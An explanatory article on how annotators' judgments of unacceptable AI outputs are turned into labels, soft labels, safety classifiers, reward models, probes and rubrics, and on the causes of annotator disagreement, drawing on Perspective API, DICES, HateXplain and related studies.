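# Compressing human judgments of unacceptable AI outputs into learned representations

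## From people's objections to a learned score

Developers of chatbots and image generators need to know which outputs people find unacceptable, and they learn this largely by asking annotators whether each output is acceptable. Annotators usually decide by reference to a policy, the written statement of what counts as a violation. One annotator's verdict on one output is a judgment. People can't review every answer a chatbot gives, so developers use the judgments they have collected to build a small, fast substitute, such as a program that scores new outputs or a page of written criteria.

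A judgment passes through four steps, and each can lose information. First, a person's reason becomes a label. Next, several people's labels become one value. Many such values then set the weights of a model, the adjustable numbers inside it. Finally, a threshold turns the model's score into a decision to allow or block.

The best-known system of this sort is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched in 2017 to score comments written by people. The free service takes a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how toxic it is. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems, and AI developers later used it both to clean the text they trained language models on and to grade what those models wrote. Jigsaw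 will switch it off on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers have studied nearly every part of it, which makes it a useful example.

### A reason becomes a label

In *DisaBench*, a Microsoft test of how language models treat disabled users, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) report a case in which a blind person asks a chatbot how to cook an egg, and the chatbot suggests touching the hot pan to check whether the egg is done. Anyone who objects can explain in a sentence that a person who follows this advice will burn their hand. But the annotators, who had experience of disability themselves, could only label each response harmful or safe, so a response that pities the user gets the same label as one that injures them.

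Compressing an objection into a learned score first discards the reason for the objection and its severity. Severity is easier to keep. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate each of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, giving a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of a 0 and one about trafficking children as an example of a 100. Most safety data is less detailed. Li and colleagues complain that it treats harm as a yes-or-no matter and contains too many clear cases.

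A bare label can also reflect a different judgment from the one the developer wanted. Many safety datasets give a single label to a user's request and a model's reply together. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found that some annotators marked conversations unsafe because the user had behaved badly, although their instructions were to judge only the reply. Perspective had a related fault. Its published definition of toxicity required a comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of the discussion, but the instructions to annotators required only one of the two.

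Some researchers ask people to explain their judgments. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), in which readers compared passages of prose, required a written rationale for each choice, because a choice alone might reflect the reader's values, an ambiguous task, a near-tie or some hidden context (anything that influenced the judgment but never reaches the model that learns from it). Oesterling and colleagues argue against asking for reasons because it adds greatly to the cost and because people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. The second objection matters less if the developer wants arguments about the output rather than an account of how the annotator decided. "You will burn your hand" is a good reason to reject the answer about the egg, whether or not it was the annotator's actual reason.

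### Several labels become one value

Developers usually ask more than one person about each output, and the answers often differ. A rule that turns these answers into a single value is called an aggregation. In the standard procedure, as Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Jury Learning*, the developer takes a majority vote and stores the winning verdict as the item's "ground truth". This majority label leaves out any other verdicts the annotators gave. The main alternative is a soft label, which records the share of annotators who gave each verdict. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which treats aggregation as a problem in voting theory, notes that soft labels can preserve legitimate disagreement but that single labels remain more common.

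A majority label can hide how often annotators disagree. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had three native speakers of the relevant Arabic dialect judge whether each of 6,731 YouTube comments was sexist. The three split on 34.1% of the comments. All three called 24.3% sexist, and exactly two called another 18.1% sexist. More than four in ten of the comments with a majority label of "sexist" therefore had a dissenter, and the label does not distinguish those comments from the unanimous ones.

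Developers also resolve disagreements between annotators in other ways. For *DisaBench*, two annotators judged each of 525 responses and disagreed on 143. Another person, an expert in probing models for failures, then labeled 57 of those harmful and 86 safe. Some developers weight annotators by estimated reliability. If they estimate reliability from agreement with the other annotators, someone who regularly notices something the others miss will count for less. Other developers discard difficult cases. *Shieldstral* (2026), which describes a classifier for text and images, drops any training example whose label differs from a language model's. *GuardPaint* (2026), on filtering generated images, excludes every image in a "dead zone" around the cut-off. Discarding these cases removes mistakes, but it also removes the cases on which people would have been most likely to disagree.

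A soft label is a partial remedy. Suppose the same ten people judge three outputs twice. All ten object to output A. Three object to output B, and those three are the members of the group that B mocks. Three also object to output C the first time, but the second time those three don't object and a different three do.

| Output | Who objects at first | Who objects when asked again | Majority label | Soft label |
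|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all ten | all ten | unacceptable | 1.0 |
| B | the three members of the mocked group | the same three | acceptable | 0.3 |
| C | three people | a different three | acceptable | 0.3 |

The majority label marks only A. The soft label also records that some people objected to B and C, but it gives both the same score, 0.3. The objection to B is stable, and the people who hold it have something in common, while six of the ten people changed their minds about C when asked again. A developer might reasonably block B and leave C alone, or rewrite the policy to make cases like C clearer, but couldn't choose between these options from the score alone.

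So a count leaves out who objected and whether they would object again. A developer who keeps each annotator's verdict with some information about the annotator can spot the pattern in B after one round, but needs a second round to spot C. Gordon and colleagues make the point about who objected when they write that what matters is often "who disagrees and why", whereas a distribution gives only how many. Keeping this information can put annotators' privacy at risk, however. To protect it, Kim and colleagues plan to publish their prompts and the models' outputs but withhold the annotations.

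Something like B appears in *DisaBench*, where each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to the categories closest to their own disability, though with only four annotators this is just suggestive. C is an exaggeration, at least compared with the Arabic comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga mixed 96 comments back in for a second judgment, and individuals repeated their earlier verdict 93.4% of the time. Even if every reversal was on a contested comment, and the repeated comments were about as contested as the rest, annotators would reverse roughly one in five verdicts on contested comments, compared with six in ten in C. Those annotators had detailed guidelines and long practice, and a hurried crowd may well be less consistent. Most real outputs with a soft label of 0.3 are probably somewhere between B and C, and the label does not show where.

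### Many values become a model's weights

The developer now has a long list of outputs, each with a value, and wants values for outputs not on the list. There are four common compact forms for this.

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, outputs the probability that a text or image breaks a policy. Developers train it on labelled examples and place it between a user and an AI system to catch violations. The classifier in *Shieldstral* receives a piece of content together with a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" and has to answer yes or no. Internally it assigns a number to each answer, z_yes and z_no, and its score is

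s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

which always falls between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights, over some 54 million examples, to shrink a penalty called cross-entropy. For an output with the target value t, the penalty on the score s is −t·log(s) − (1−t)·log(1−s), and it is smallest when s equals t. A majority label therefore pulls the score for B towards 0, and a soft label pulls it towards 0.3. Feeding in the ten verdicts one by one, without names, changes nothing, because the ten penalties add up to ten times the penalty for the soft label.

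A reward model learns from comparisons in which annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes training as turning these choices into a scoring function that gives the preferred response the higher score. Developers then use the scores to train another model to produce responses that score well. An annotator's objection to a response is recorded only as a preference for the other one. Annotators pick a better response even when both are unacceptable, so the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds that annotators make these choices under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often under time pressure.

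The third form uses an embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents a text, an image or a person. Developers take a model's internal embeddings of many labelled examples and fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds one direction along which the acceptable and unacceptable examples separate. To score a new text, they measure how far its embedding lies along that direction. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report on probes that Google DeepMind uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive because they add almost no computation, since the monitored model computes the embeddings anyway, and because they need little data. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that 100 labelled examples of each kind were enough to find a direction separating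 harmful from harmless prompts.

A rubric is a written list of things an output should do or avoid. *Rubricon* (2026) defines it as a set of pass-or-fail criteria, each with a weight. People or language models write the criteria, and a grader, usually another model, checks an output against each of them. The score is the weighted sum of the results, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes as a training signal in its own right. Of the four forms, only a rubric can keep the reason for an objection explicit. For example, "does not tell a blind user to touch a hot surface" could be a criterion. But *Rubricon* recommends leaving out subjective or complex criteria that a simple grader cannot mark reliably. The hot-surface criterion would probably stay, but a criterion about pity would be an early candidate for removal, because the annotators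 for *DisaBench* agreed on pity little more than chance would predict.

A model can use only what it receives as input. Perspective received a short text without information about who was speaking or to whom, so it gave an insult between friends the same score as the same insult from a stranger. A model can also learn the wrong feature from its training examples. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely because it named an identity.

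### A score becomes a decision

Someone has to pick a threshold before a score can be used to block outputs. The usual choice is 0.5, which has little justification beyond convention. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that two widely used classifiers best balanced missed violations against false alarms at a threshold near 0.1.

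Whether an output is acceptable depends partly on the platform's policy. The platform X permits consensual adult content if users label it, while some Reddit communities don't allow it. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels can only apply the definition of harm its annotators used. They train theirs to give a severity score from 0 to 100, and suggest a threshold of 20 for a strict platform, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one.

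The choice of threshold also depends on how many false alarms a company will tolerate. Nearly all the traffic to a popular chatbot is harmless, and companies do not want to block it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) notes that guard models in production therefore run at a small false-alarm rate, and Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms the heaviest weight when they set the thresholds for their probes. Keeping false alarms low can mean missing many harmful prompts. One classifier tested in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones 94% of the time, but it caught only 30% of the harmful ones when the threshold limited false alarms to 1%.

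A classifier that has learned the soft labels perfectly scores A at 1.0 and B and C at 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, it blocks A and passes the other two, as it would if the developer had used majority labels. With a threshold of 0.25, it blocks all three. Because B and C have the same score, no threshold can separate them.

A developer also cannot assume that a score of 0.3 means three in ten people would object. Perspective's score did not correspond to the share of annotators who agreed, or to how bad a comment was, and researchers who used it set their own thresholds, often without reporting them. Jigsaw also sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which rescoring a well-known set of prompts with a later version moved about 10,000 of them from toxic to non-toxic.

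### Fidelity and reach

How well any of these compact forms reproduces the judgments that went into it depends on which judgments one checks. Gordon and colleagues cite a comment-toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 against majority labels, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.73 when the test properly accounted for annotators who disagreed with the majority.

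The second question is whether the form extends to cases that nobody judged. These may be new examples of a familiar violation or a kind of violation absent from the labelled data. A form can do well on the first question and badly on the second. For example, the probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts performed poorly on long ones, even though the type of misuse was the same. Success on the second question can also be harmful. If a classifier learns from majority labels to let B through and generalizes perfectly, it will let through every later output that mocks the same group in the same way.

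## Why people disagree about whether an output is unacceptable

A majority vote corrects the mistake when a few annotators click the wrong button, but it also overrules the few who recognise an insult that the rest missed. So whether the vote removes noise or information depends on why people disagree. There are at least five possible reasons, which the table applies to an invented case where a chatbot jokes about a religious group and one annotator out of ten marks the joke unacceptable.

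| Cause | What happened in this case | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or misread instructions | She meant to click "acceptable", or she judged the user's request instead of the reply | Show her the instructions and her answer again, and see whether she corrects it |
| Ambiguous policy | The policy bans "demeaning" content, and she thinks this includes jokes | Rewrite the policy to settle whether jokes count, and see whether the disagreement goes away |
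| Different threshold | All ten find the joke mildly demeaning, but only she would block mild cases | Ask for severity scores or rankings, and look for the same order with a different cut-off |
| Different values | She thinks mocking a religion is wrong, and the others think it is fair | Look for a different order that survives a clearer policy and a repeat rating, and perhaps follows group or belief |
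| Instability | She would have passed the same joke yesterday | Ask her again later, without a reminder |

### One right answer or several

The older tradition treats disagreement as error around a true answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records in which several doctors may question the same patient and record different answers. Their method estimates the true answers and each doctor's error rates together. It starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates how often each doctor departs from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

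Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a small example about word meanings, which carries over to AI outputs. Suppose 20% of outputs are truly unacceptable. One annotator flags 75% of the unacceptable outputs but also 40% of the acceptable ones. A second flags 65% and 30%, and a third, who is more accurate, flags 90% and 20%. The first two flag a certain output and the third passes it. The model multiplies the share of outputs of each kind by the chance that each annotator would have answered as they did:

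unacceptable: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

acceptable: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The model's probability that the output is unacceptable is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 0.11, even though two of the three annotators flagged it.

Where a true answer exists, modeling each annotator's errors is better than counting votes. The model gives careless annotators less weight, and it can still use a consistently strict annotator's labels because it corrects for the strictness. But it assumes that each output has one true answer and cannot detect when that assumption is false, so it tends to treat a minority's regular objections as false alarms.

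Perspectivism is the view that more than one verdict on the same item can be legitimate. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold. She accepts that a single truth makes sense for a question like "Does this image contain a bird?" but not for "Is this comment toxic?" She asks researchers to publish every annotator's verdict and cites evidence that training only on items with high agreement can make a model worse.

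Plank counts lapses of attention as errors, and lists telling them apart from genuine variation as an unsolved problem. The older view and perspectivism differ over the variation that remains once errors are removed. The older view seems right for a question like whether a reply contains someone's home address, and perspectivism seems right for whether a joke is demeaning. Under perspectivism, the developer still has to decide whether the chatbot should tell the joke.

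*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on labelling toxic comments, suggests separating disagreement that shrinks when annotators get more context, expertise or time from disagreement that doesn't. Developers can check which kind each cause produces.

### Slips and misread instructions

The most direct way to check for careless mistakes is to have annotators review their own answers. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) did this in *ToxiREX* with Reddit comments. Three annotators had answered a series of questions about what each comment implied, such as whom it was about and whether it attributed something good or bad to them. The review covered 47 English comments that all three agreed had a potentially toxic implication. The annotators reread their answers beside the others', corrected their mistakes, and classified the remaining differences.

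Before the review, all three annotators gave the same answer on between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. Slips alone explained the disagreement on another 2% to 21%. Many other differences disappeared once the annotators accepted each other's answers as also correct. One commenter, for example, asked whether an earthquake was God's punishment for President Erdogan's turning Turkey into an Islamic state. One annotator recorded that harm had come to Muslim Turks, and another that Erdogan had behaved badly. The comment implies both, but the annotators had to choose one main implication. After they corrected slips and accepted each other's answers, agreement was at least 72% on every question.

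That is a large change, though agreement on the complete description of a comment rose only from 4% to 43%. Some annotators may also have accepted a colleague's answer out of politeness. More importantly, the three had already agreed that something was wrong with these 47 comments, so the disagreements they resolved were about what was wrong. Agreement on whether a comment was potentially toxic at all averaged 0.42 across six languages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review did not cover disagreements of that kind.

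Few developers can afford such a review, so they look for signs of carelessness instead. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google dataset for which 123 people in the United States judged the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and testers trying to provoke an unsafe reply. The researchers excluded 19 people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), who analysed these judgments together with a larger set in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, list a third warning sign, disagreeing with other annotators unusually often. They inspected suspected annotators by hand before excluding anyone. But a careless annotator and a sincere one with unpopular values can both disagree with nearly everybody, and their judgments may not be enough to tell them apart.

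### Policies that allow two readings

Two annotators can follow the same policy faithfully and still apply different rules. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Asking them again will not expose the problem, because each will give the same answer. The developer has to rewrite the instructions and see whether the disagreement goes away.

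The wording of a question can change how much groups of raters differ. For *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) recruited 630 raters to score about 1,000 AI-generated images from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe). Raters scored how harmful each image was to them, and separately how harmful other people would find it. On the first question, women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85, a gap of 0.23. On the second, women averaged 1.33 and men 1.24, and the gap fell to 0.09. The gap between Black and White raters fell from 0.43 to 0.20.

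A policy that asks only whether an image is "harmful" lets each annotator decide whether to answer for themselves or for other people. If men more often answer for themselves and women more often answer for other people, the results will show a difference between the sexes that comes partly from the policy. Nobody could tell how much of that difference arose because men and women interpreted the question differently and how much arose from their values.

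Another test is to ask annotators to highlight the words that decided their verdict, as in the hate-speech dataset HateXplain. Two people who highlight different words are probably judging different features of the text. If they highlight the same words but reach opposite verdicts, a difference in strictness or values becomes more likely, although they may still understand the policy differently. Oesterling and colleagues instead use "annotator policy models" to infer a person's rules from their verdicts.

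### Strictness and values

Two people who agree on which outputs are worst may still draw the line in different places. A comparison with professionals in the DICES data seems at first to be an example. Aroyo and colleagues had trust-and-safety experts label the same 350 conversations. The experts said "unsafe" where the majority said "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%.

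On images, however, Rastogi and colleagues found that experts were less strict than the more diverse annotators. On 25% of the images, the experts said "safe" and the diverse annotators said "unsafe". The two groups differed most over stereotypes and other bias. The experts had trained on a specific set of safety policies, which Rastogi and colleagues suspect have gaps. So a difference that looks like strictness in one dataset may come from what the policy covers.

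Differences between groups help rule out slips, because random slips would not vary with race or age. In one conversation that Homan and colleagues describe, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully said it would wait. Of the 104 people left after the exclusions, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black annotators, 70% said "unsafe", compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators. A panel of only those White annotators would not have had a majority for "unsafe". The most likely explanation here is that Black annotators gave more weight to the history behind the phrase, although the numbers alone would also fit a group that was stricter about everything.

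Most group differences are much less stark than in this conversation. Across 1,340 conversations and 252 annotators, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race alone or gender alone once they held other traits constant. Age had a clearer effect, and so did some combinations of traits. They estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White men to do so. But adding such combinations to their model only raised the variation explained by annotators' traits and the phase of data collection from 28.1% to 29.7%. Some groups were also tiny, with ten Indigenous annotators. For the images, the probability that a randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

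A developer who knows an annotator's group therefore knows rather little about that person's verdicts. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from noise in their data, even with over a hundred judgments of every conversation.

Experts disagree too. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to judge 360 answers that four language models had given to invented messages about mental health. After practising with a shared rubric for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm. Their agreement was poor on every factor. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and by convention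 anything below 0.40 is poor. Scores differed most on answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least on answers about ADHD, though the difference was modest (an average deviation of 0.60 points compared with 0.46).

The psychiatrists agreed least about "boundaries", meaning how clear an answer is about the limits of an AI. Rater A's scores averaged 3.8, while Rater C's averaged 2.1, with 332 of the 360 answers scored as a 2. C explained in an interview that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A developer might mistake C's scores for inattention, since DICES treated identical ratings as one sign of carelessness.

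Jafari and colleagues conclude that this is a real conflict of values. C did have a principled reason, which was that the AI cannot know a user's circumstances. But the two psychiatrists also read one word in the rubric differently, and a sentence saying whether the reminder was compulsory would probably have brought their scores much closer. They might still have disagreed about what an AI ought to do, but with the rubric's author rather than each other. Nobody tested this, so the case doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from an ambiguous policy and how much from different values.

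It is also unclear from the statistics whether this was a matter of strictness. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203 for boundaries, where 0 means chance agreement. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as one psychiatrist scoring high where the others scored low. But a constant gap in strictness can also produce a negative alpha, even if everyone would rank the answers in the same order. C gave almost every answer a 2, so there is hardly any ranking to compare with the others'.

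The two traditions would treat C very differently. In Dawid and Skene's model, an annotator who responds the same way whatever the true answer contributes nothing to the estimate. That is correct if the developer wants to know which answers are better, but the model would discard C's opinion that nearly all of them fell short.

### The same person on another day

The psychiatrists scored each answer once, so some of their disagreement may arise because the same person would score the same answer differently another time. Only repeat ratings could show how much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that annotators don't rely on memory of their first rating. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a job of 10,000 ratings costing $5,000.

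The time between ratings also matters because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, people's beliefs about toxicity change. If someone accepts a joke this year and rejects it three years later, both judgments may be sincere, and the repeat test alone won't distinguish a change in values from ordinary instability.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, an existing collection of ratings of chatbot replies, for inconsistent scores. They found 44 cases in which one person scored exactly the same reply at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave a chatbot's routine answer to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the cases show that such swings happen but not how often.

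Ghafouri and colleagues used the PluriHarms ratings to study judgments of harm. These include no exact repeats, so they compared prompts that one researcher judged equivalent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Across all annotators, the two prompts averaged 80 and 65. Ghafouri and colleagues regard the difference as a reaction to surface wording. A reader could also see the first request as sabotage and the second as reckless engineering, in which case the difference would reflect a judgment about intent.

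### When averaging does not cancel errors

Averaging removes errors only if they point in different directions. Suppose annotator j gives an output the score

y_j = t + b_j + e_j,

where t is the score the developer wants, b_j is that person's lasting tendency to score too high or too low, and e_j is random variation from one occasion to the next. As the developer asks more people, the average of the e terms shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n annotators. The average of the b terms doesn't shrink unless the tendencies happen to balance.

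Ghafouri and colleagues found evidence that annotators' errors don't cancel out. For each annotator in PluriHarms, they divided the variation in scores among prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variation among randomly chosen prompts that the same person had rated. A high ratio counted as inconsistency. The ratio correlated at −0.65 with the annotator's mean harm rating, so less consistent annotators tended to give lower ratings. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average. If the less consistent half are simply wrong, the average over everyone is about 6.6 points too low, and adding more annotators of the same sort will not correct it.

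Such a shift can change verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators who call a prompt harmful if they rate it above 50, and report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix reports a smaller effect, with 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) changing when only the more consistent half voted and 11 changing when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% figure probably comes from adding these two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The developer could not have screened out the inconsistent annotators in advance, because age, race, education and politics did little to predict the ratio.

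A high ratio probably doesn't always mean error, though, because it compares ratings of different prompts on one theme, never repeated ratings of the same prompt. PluriHarms contains two questions about household objects that people use to injure themselves, and the writer of one explains that they want to avoid the risks. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves expect a thoughtful person to rate that question as less harmful. But an annotator who does so varies more within the theme and therefore appears less consistent. Someone who gives 90 to every prompt that mentions self-injury appears very consistent and also has a higher average.

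Part of the correlation could therefore come from a difference in values or thresholds between people who judge the details of a request and people who object to its topic. If so, removing the "inconsistent" half would remove many of the most careful annotators. Testing this would require showing the same people the same prompts again.

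## What majority labels leave out

Developers usually train and test classifiers on majority labels. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 48 that settle disagreements by majority vote. If three of five annotators call a comment toxic, a classifier that agrees with them is marked correct, and the two dissenters don't affect its score. A classifier can therefore score almost perfectly even if many people disagree with its decisions.

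Majority labels leave out disagreement even when annotators apply a written rule. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, ten people judged each sampled chatbot reply against a stated rule. The dataset's labels, which a language model generated, matched the majority verdict on 82.7% of the replies but only 72.6% of the individual verdicts.

### Scoring a classifier against individuals

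*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to test a classifier against each annotator's opinion. Some disagreement comes only from annotators being inconsistent, and it would be unfair to penalise a classifier for that, so the method tries to estimate each annotator's "primary label", the verdict that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers.

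They applied the method to a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, each of which four to ten annotators had judged toxic or not. It contains 100,696 repeat judgments, in which someone saw a comment they had already judged. The first step is to estimate how often people depart from their primary label. If the chance of this is p on each occasion, a person's two answers will differ whenever exactly one of them is a departure. The rate of self-contradiction is then

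r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

Few people had judged the same comment often enough to estimate p for that person and comment, so Gordon and colleagues pooled comments with similar levels of disagreement. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called "toxic", people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which puts p at about 0.176.

The second step recovers the stable opinions. If a share t of annotators have "toxic" as their primary label, the share who actually say "toxic" will be s = t(1 − p) + (1 − t)p. Rearranging gives

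t = (s − p) / (1 − 2p).

If six of ten annotators called a comment toxic, the corrected share is t = (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 0.65, so the minority shrinks from 40% to 35%. For a minority smaller than p (here 17.6%), the formula gives a negative number, which the method sets to zero, treating all of the dissent as noise.

Finally, Gordon and colleagues draw ten verdicts for each comment at random from the corrected shares and compare the classifier's one prediction with all ten. Any ordinary performance measure can be applied to these comparisons, but they mainly discuss ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. When individual verdicts replace majority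 labels, a contested comment belongs partly to both the toxic and non-toxic groups.

The best published model for this task had a ROC AUC of 0.95 against majority labels. Gordon and colleagues considered an ideal classifier that always predicts the majority label, which would score 1.0 on that usual test, and found that it scored 0.73 against individuals' labels. A real model, built on a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition, fell from 0.97 against majority labels to 0.73 against individuals' labels.

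Majority voting here mostly discards "toxic" verdicts. The ideal classifier matched only 49% of them. It must have matched about 97% of the "not toxic" verdicts, since the ROC AUC of a classifier that answers only yes or no is the average of these two shares. Most verdicts in the dataset are "not toxic", so the classifier agreed with roughly nine in ten overall. About half of the stable "toxic" verdicts were on comments that most annotators accepted.

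Inconsistency explains little of this. Without the correction for it, the ideal classifier scored 0.70 instead of 0.73. The method also doesn't produce low scores on every task. Always predicting the majority label matched 99.7% of individual verdicts on a test of which meaning of a word a sentence uses, but 62.6% on judging the credibility of news articles.

Gordon and colleagues describe 0.73 as the best score any classifier could get, but that limit applies only to classifiers that answer yes or no. A classifier that gave graded ratings could get a higher score by ranking a comment that 40% of people object to above one that nobody objects to. But a platform that has to remove or keep each comment would still face the same objections.

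The correction is also rough. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 577 comments that at least one person had judged three or more times, using each person's most frequent answer as the truth. The correction moved the ROC AUC only 35.5% of the way from the uncorrected value to the true one. It treats all comments with a similar split alike, so it cannot distinguish a comment that the same three people out of ten always object to from one that a different three object to each time. It also cannot detect someone who misreads the policy in the same way every time, because that person's primary label never changes.

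The same problem affects AI judges, the language models that grade other models' outputs. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that judges chosen for their agreement with a single aggregated label can perform up to 34% worse than judges chosen by other methods.

### Split verdicts on hate speech

For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, and had three crowdworkers label each one as hate speech, offensive or normal. They dropped the 919 posts on which all three chose different labels, so every remaining disagreement is two against one. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found these two-against-one splits in 48.7% of the training posts.

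Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of BERT, an older and fairly small language model. The first learned from majority labels and the second from soft labels. The third learned to predict each of 106 annotators' labels separately and averaged the predictions.

| Result on the test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | Annotators separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when all three annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
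| Accuracy when they split | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on splits with the majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Predictions on split posts that matched the dissenter | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Average confidence when wrong on a hate/offensive split | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The researchers conclude that majority voting silences minorities, that changes in training cannot repair this, and that developers must change how they collect judgments. The accuracy figures are poor evidence for this, because a prediction counts as correct only if it matches the majority label. A model that learned to side with dissenters would score lower. The drop in accuracy from 80% to 58% shows that majority labels are harder to predict when people disagree, which would happen whether the dissenters had different values or had clicked the wrong button.

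Counting agreement with each annotator would be more informative. On a split post, a prediction agrees with two of the three annotators if it matches the majority and one if it matches the dissenter, so the maximum possible agreement is 67%. Based on the reported figures, the three models agreed with about 48%, 49% and 47% of individual verdicts on these posts. The two alternatives to majority labels therefore did little to improve agreement with individual annotators either, at least when the model had to give one answer.

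But soft labels are meant to preserve the share of annotators who chose each label. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same dataset and measured the divergence between predicted and actual shares, where 0 means they are identical. With one training method, switching to soft labels reduced the divergence from 0.180 to 0.118, while accuracy against majority labels fell only from 69.6% to 68.7%. With another, the divergence rose slightly, from 0.125 to 0.139. Soft labels can therefore help a model preserve disagreement, depending on the training method, and accuracy against majority labels may not show the improvement. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that grouping annotators who tend to agree gave better results than either majority labels or a separate model of each person.

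Muhumuza and colleagues also argue that disagreement is concentrated at the boundary between hateful and offensive posts. Of the 950 split posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) divided the annotators between those two labels. That is only moderately above the third that each pair of labels would receive if splits were spread evenly, and the paper doesn't report a test of the difference. The chi-square test reported alongside the figure (p < 0.0001) is for whether annotators split more often on posts with some majority labels than with others. They split on 67.9% of posts with the majority label "offensive", 50.5% of those labelled "hate speech" and 35.5% of those labelled "normal". This is unsurprising if people treat "offensive" as the middle option, since they can then depart from it in either direction.

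The other 57.4% matter more for a filter that either blocks or allows posts, because in those cases the annotators disagreed about whether anything was wrong with the post. Of the 782 posts with the majority label "normal", 278 had one annotator who called the post offensive or hateful, a judgment the majority label does not record.

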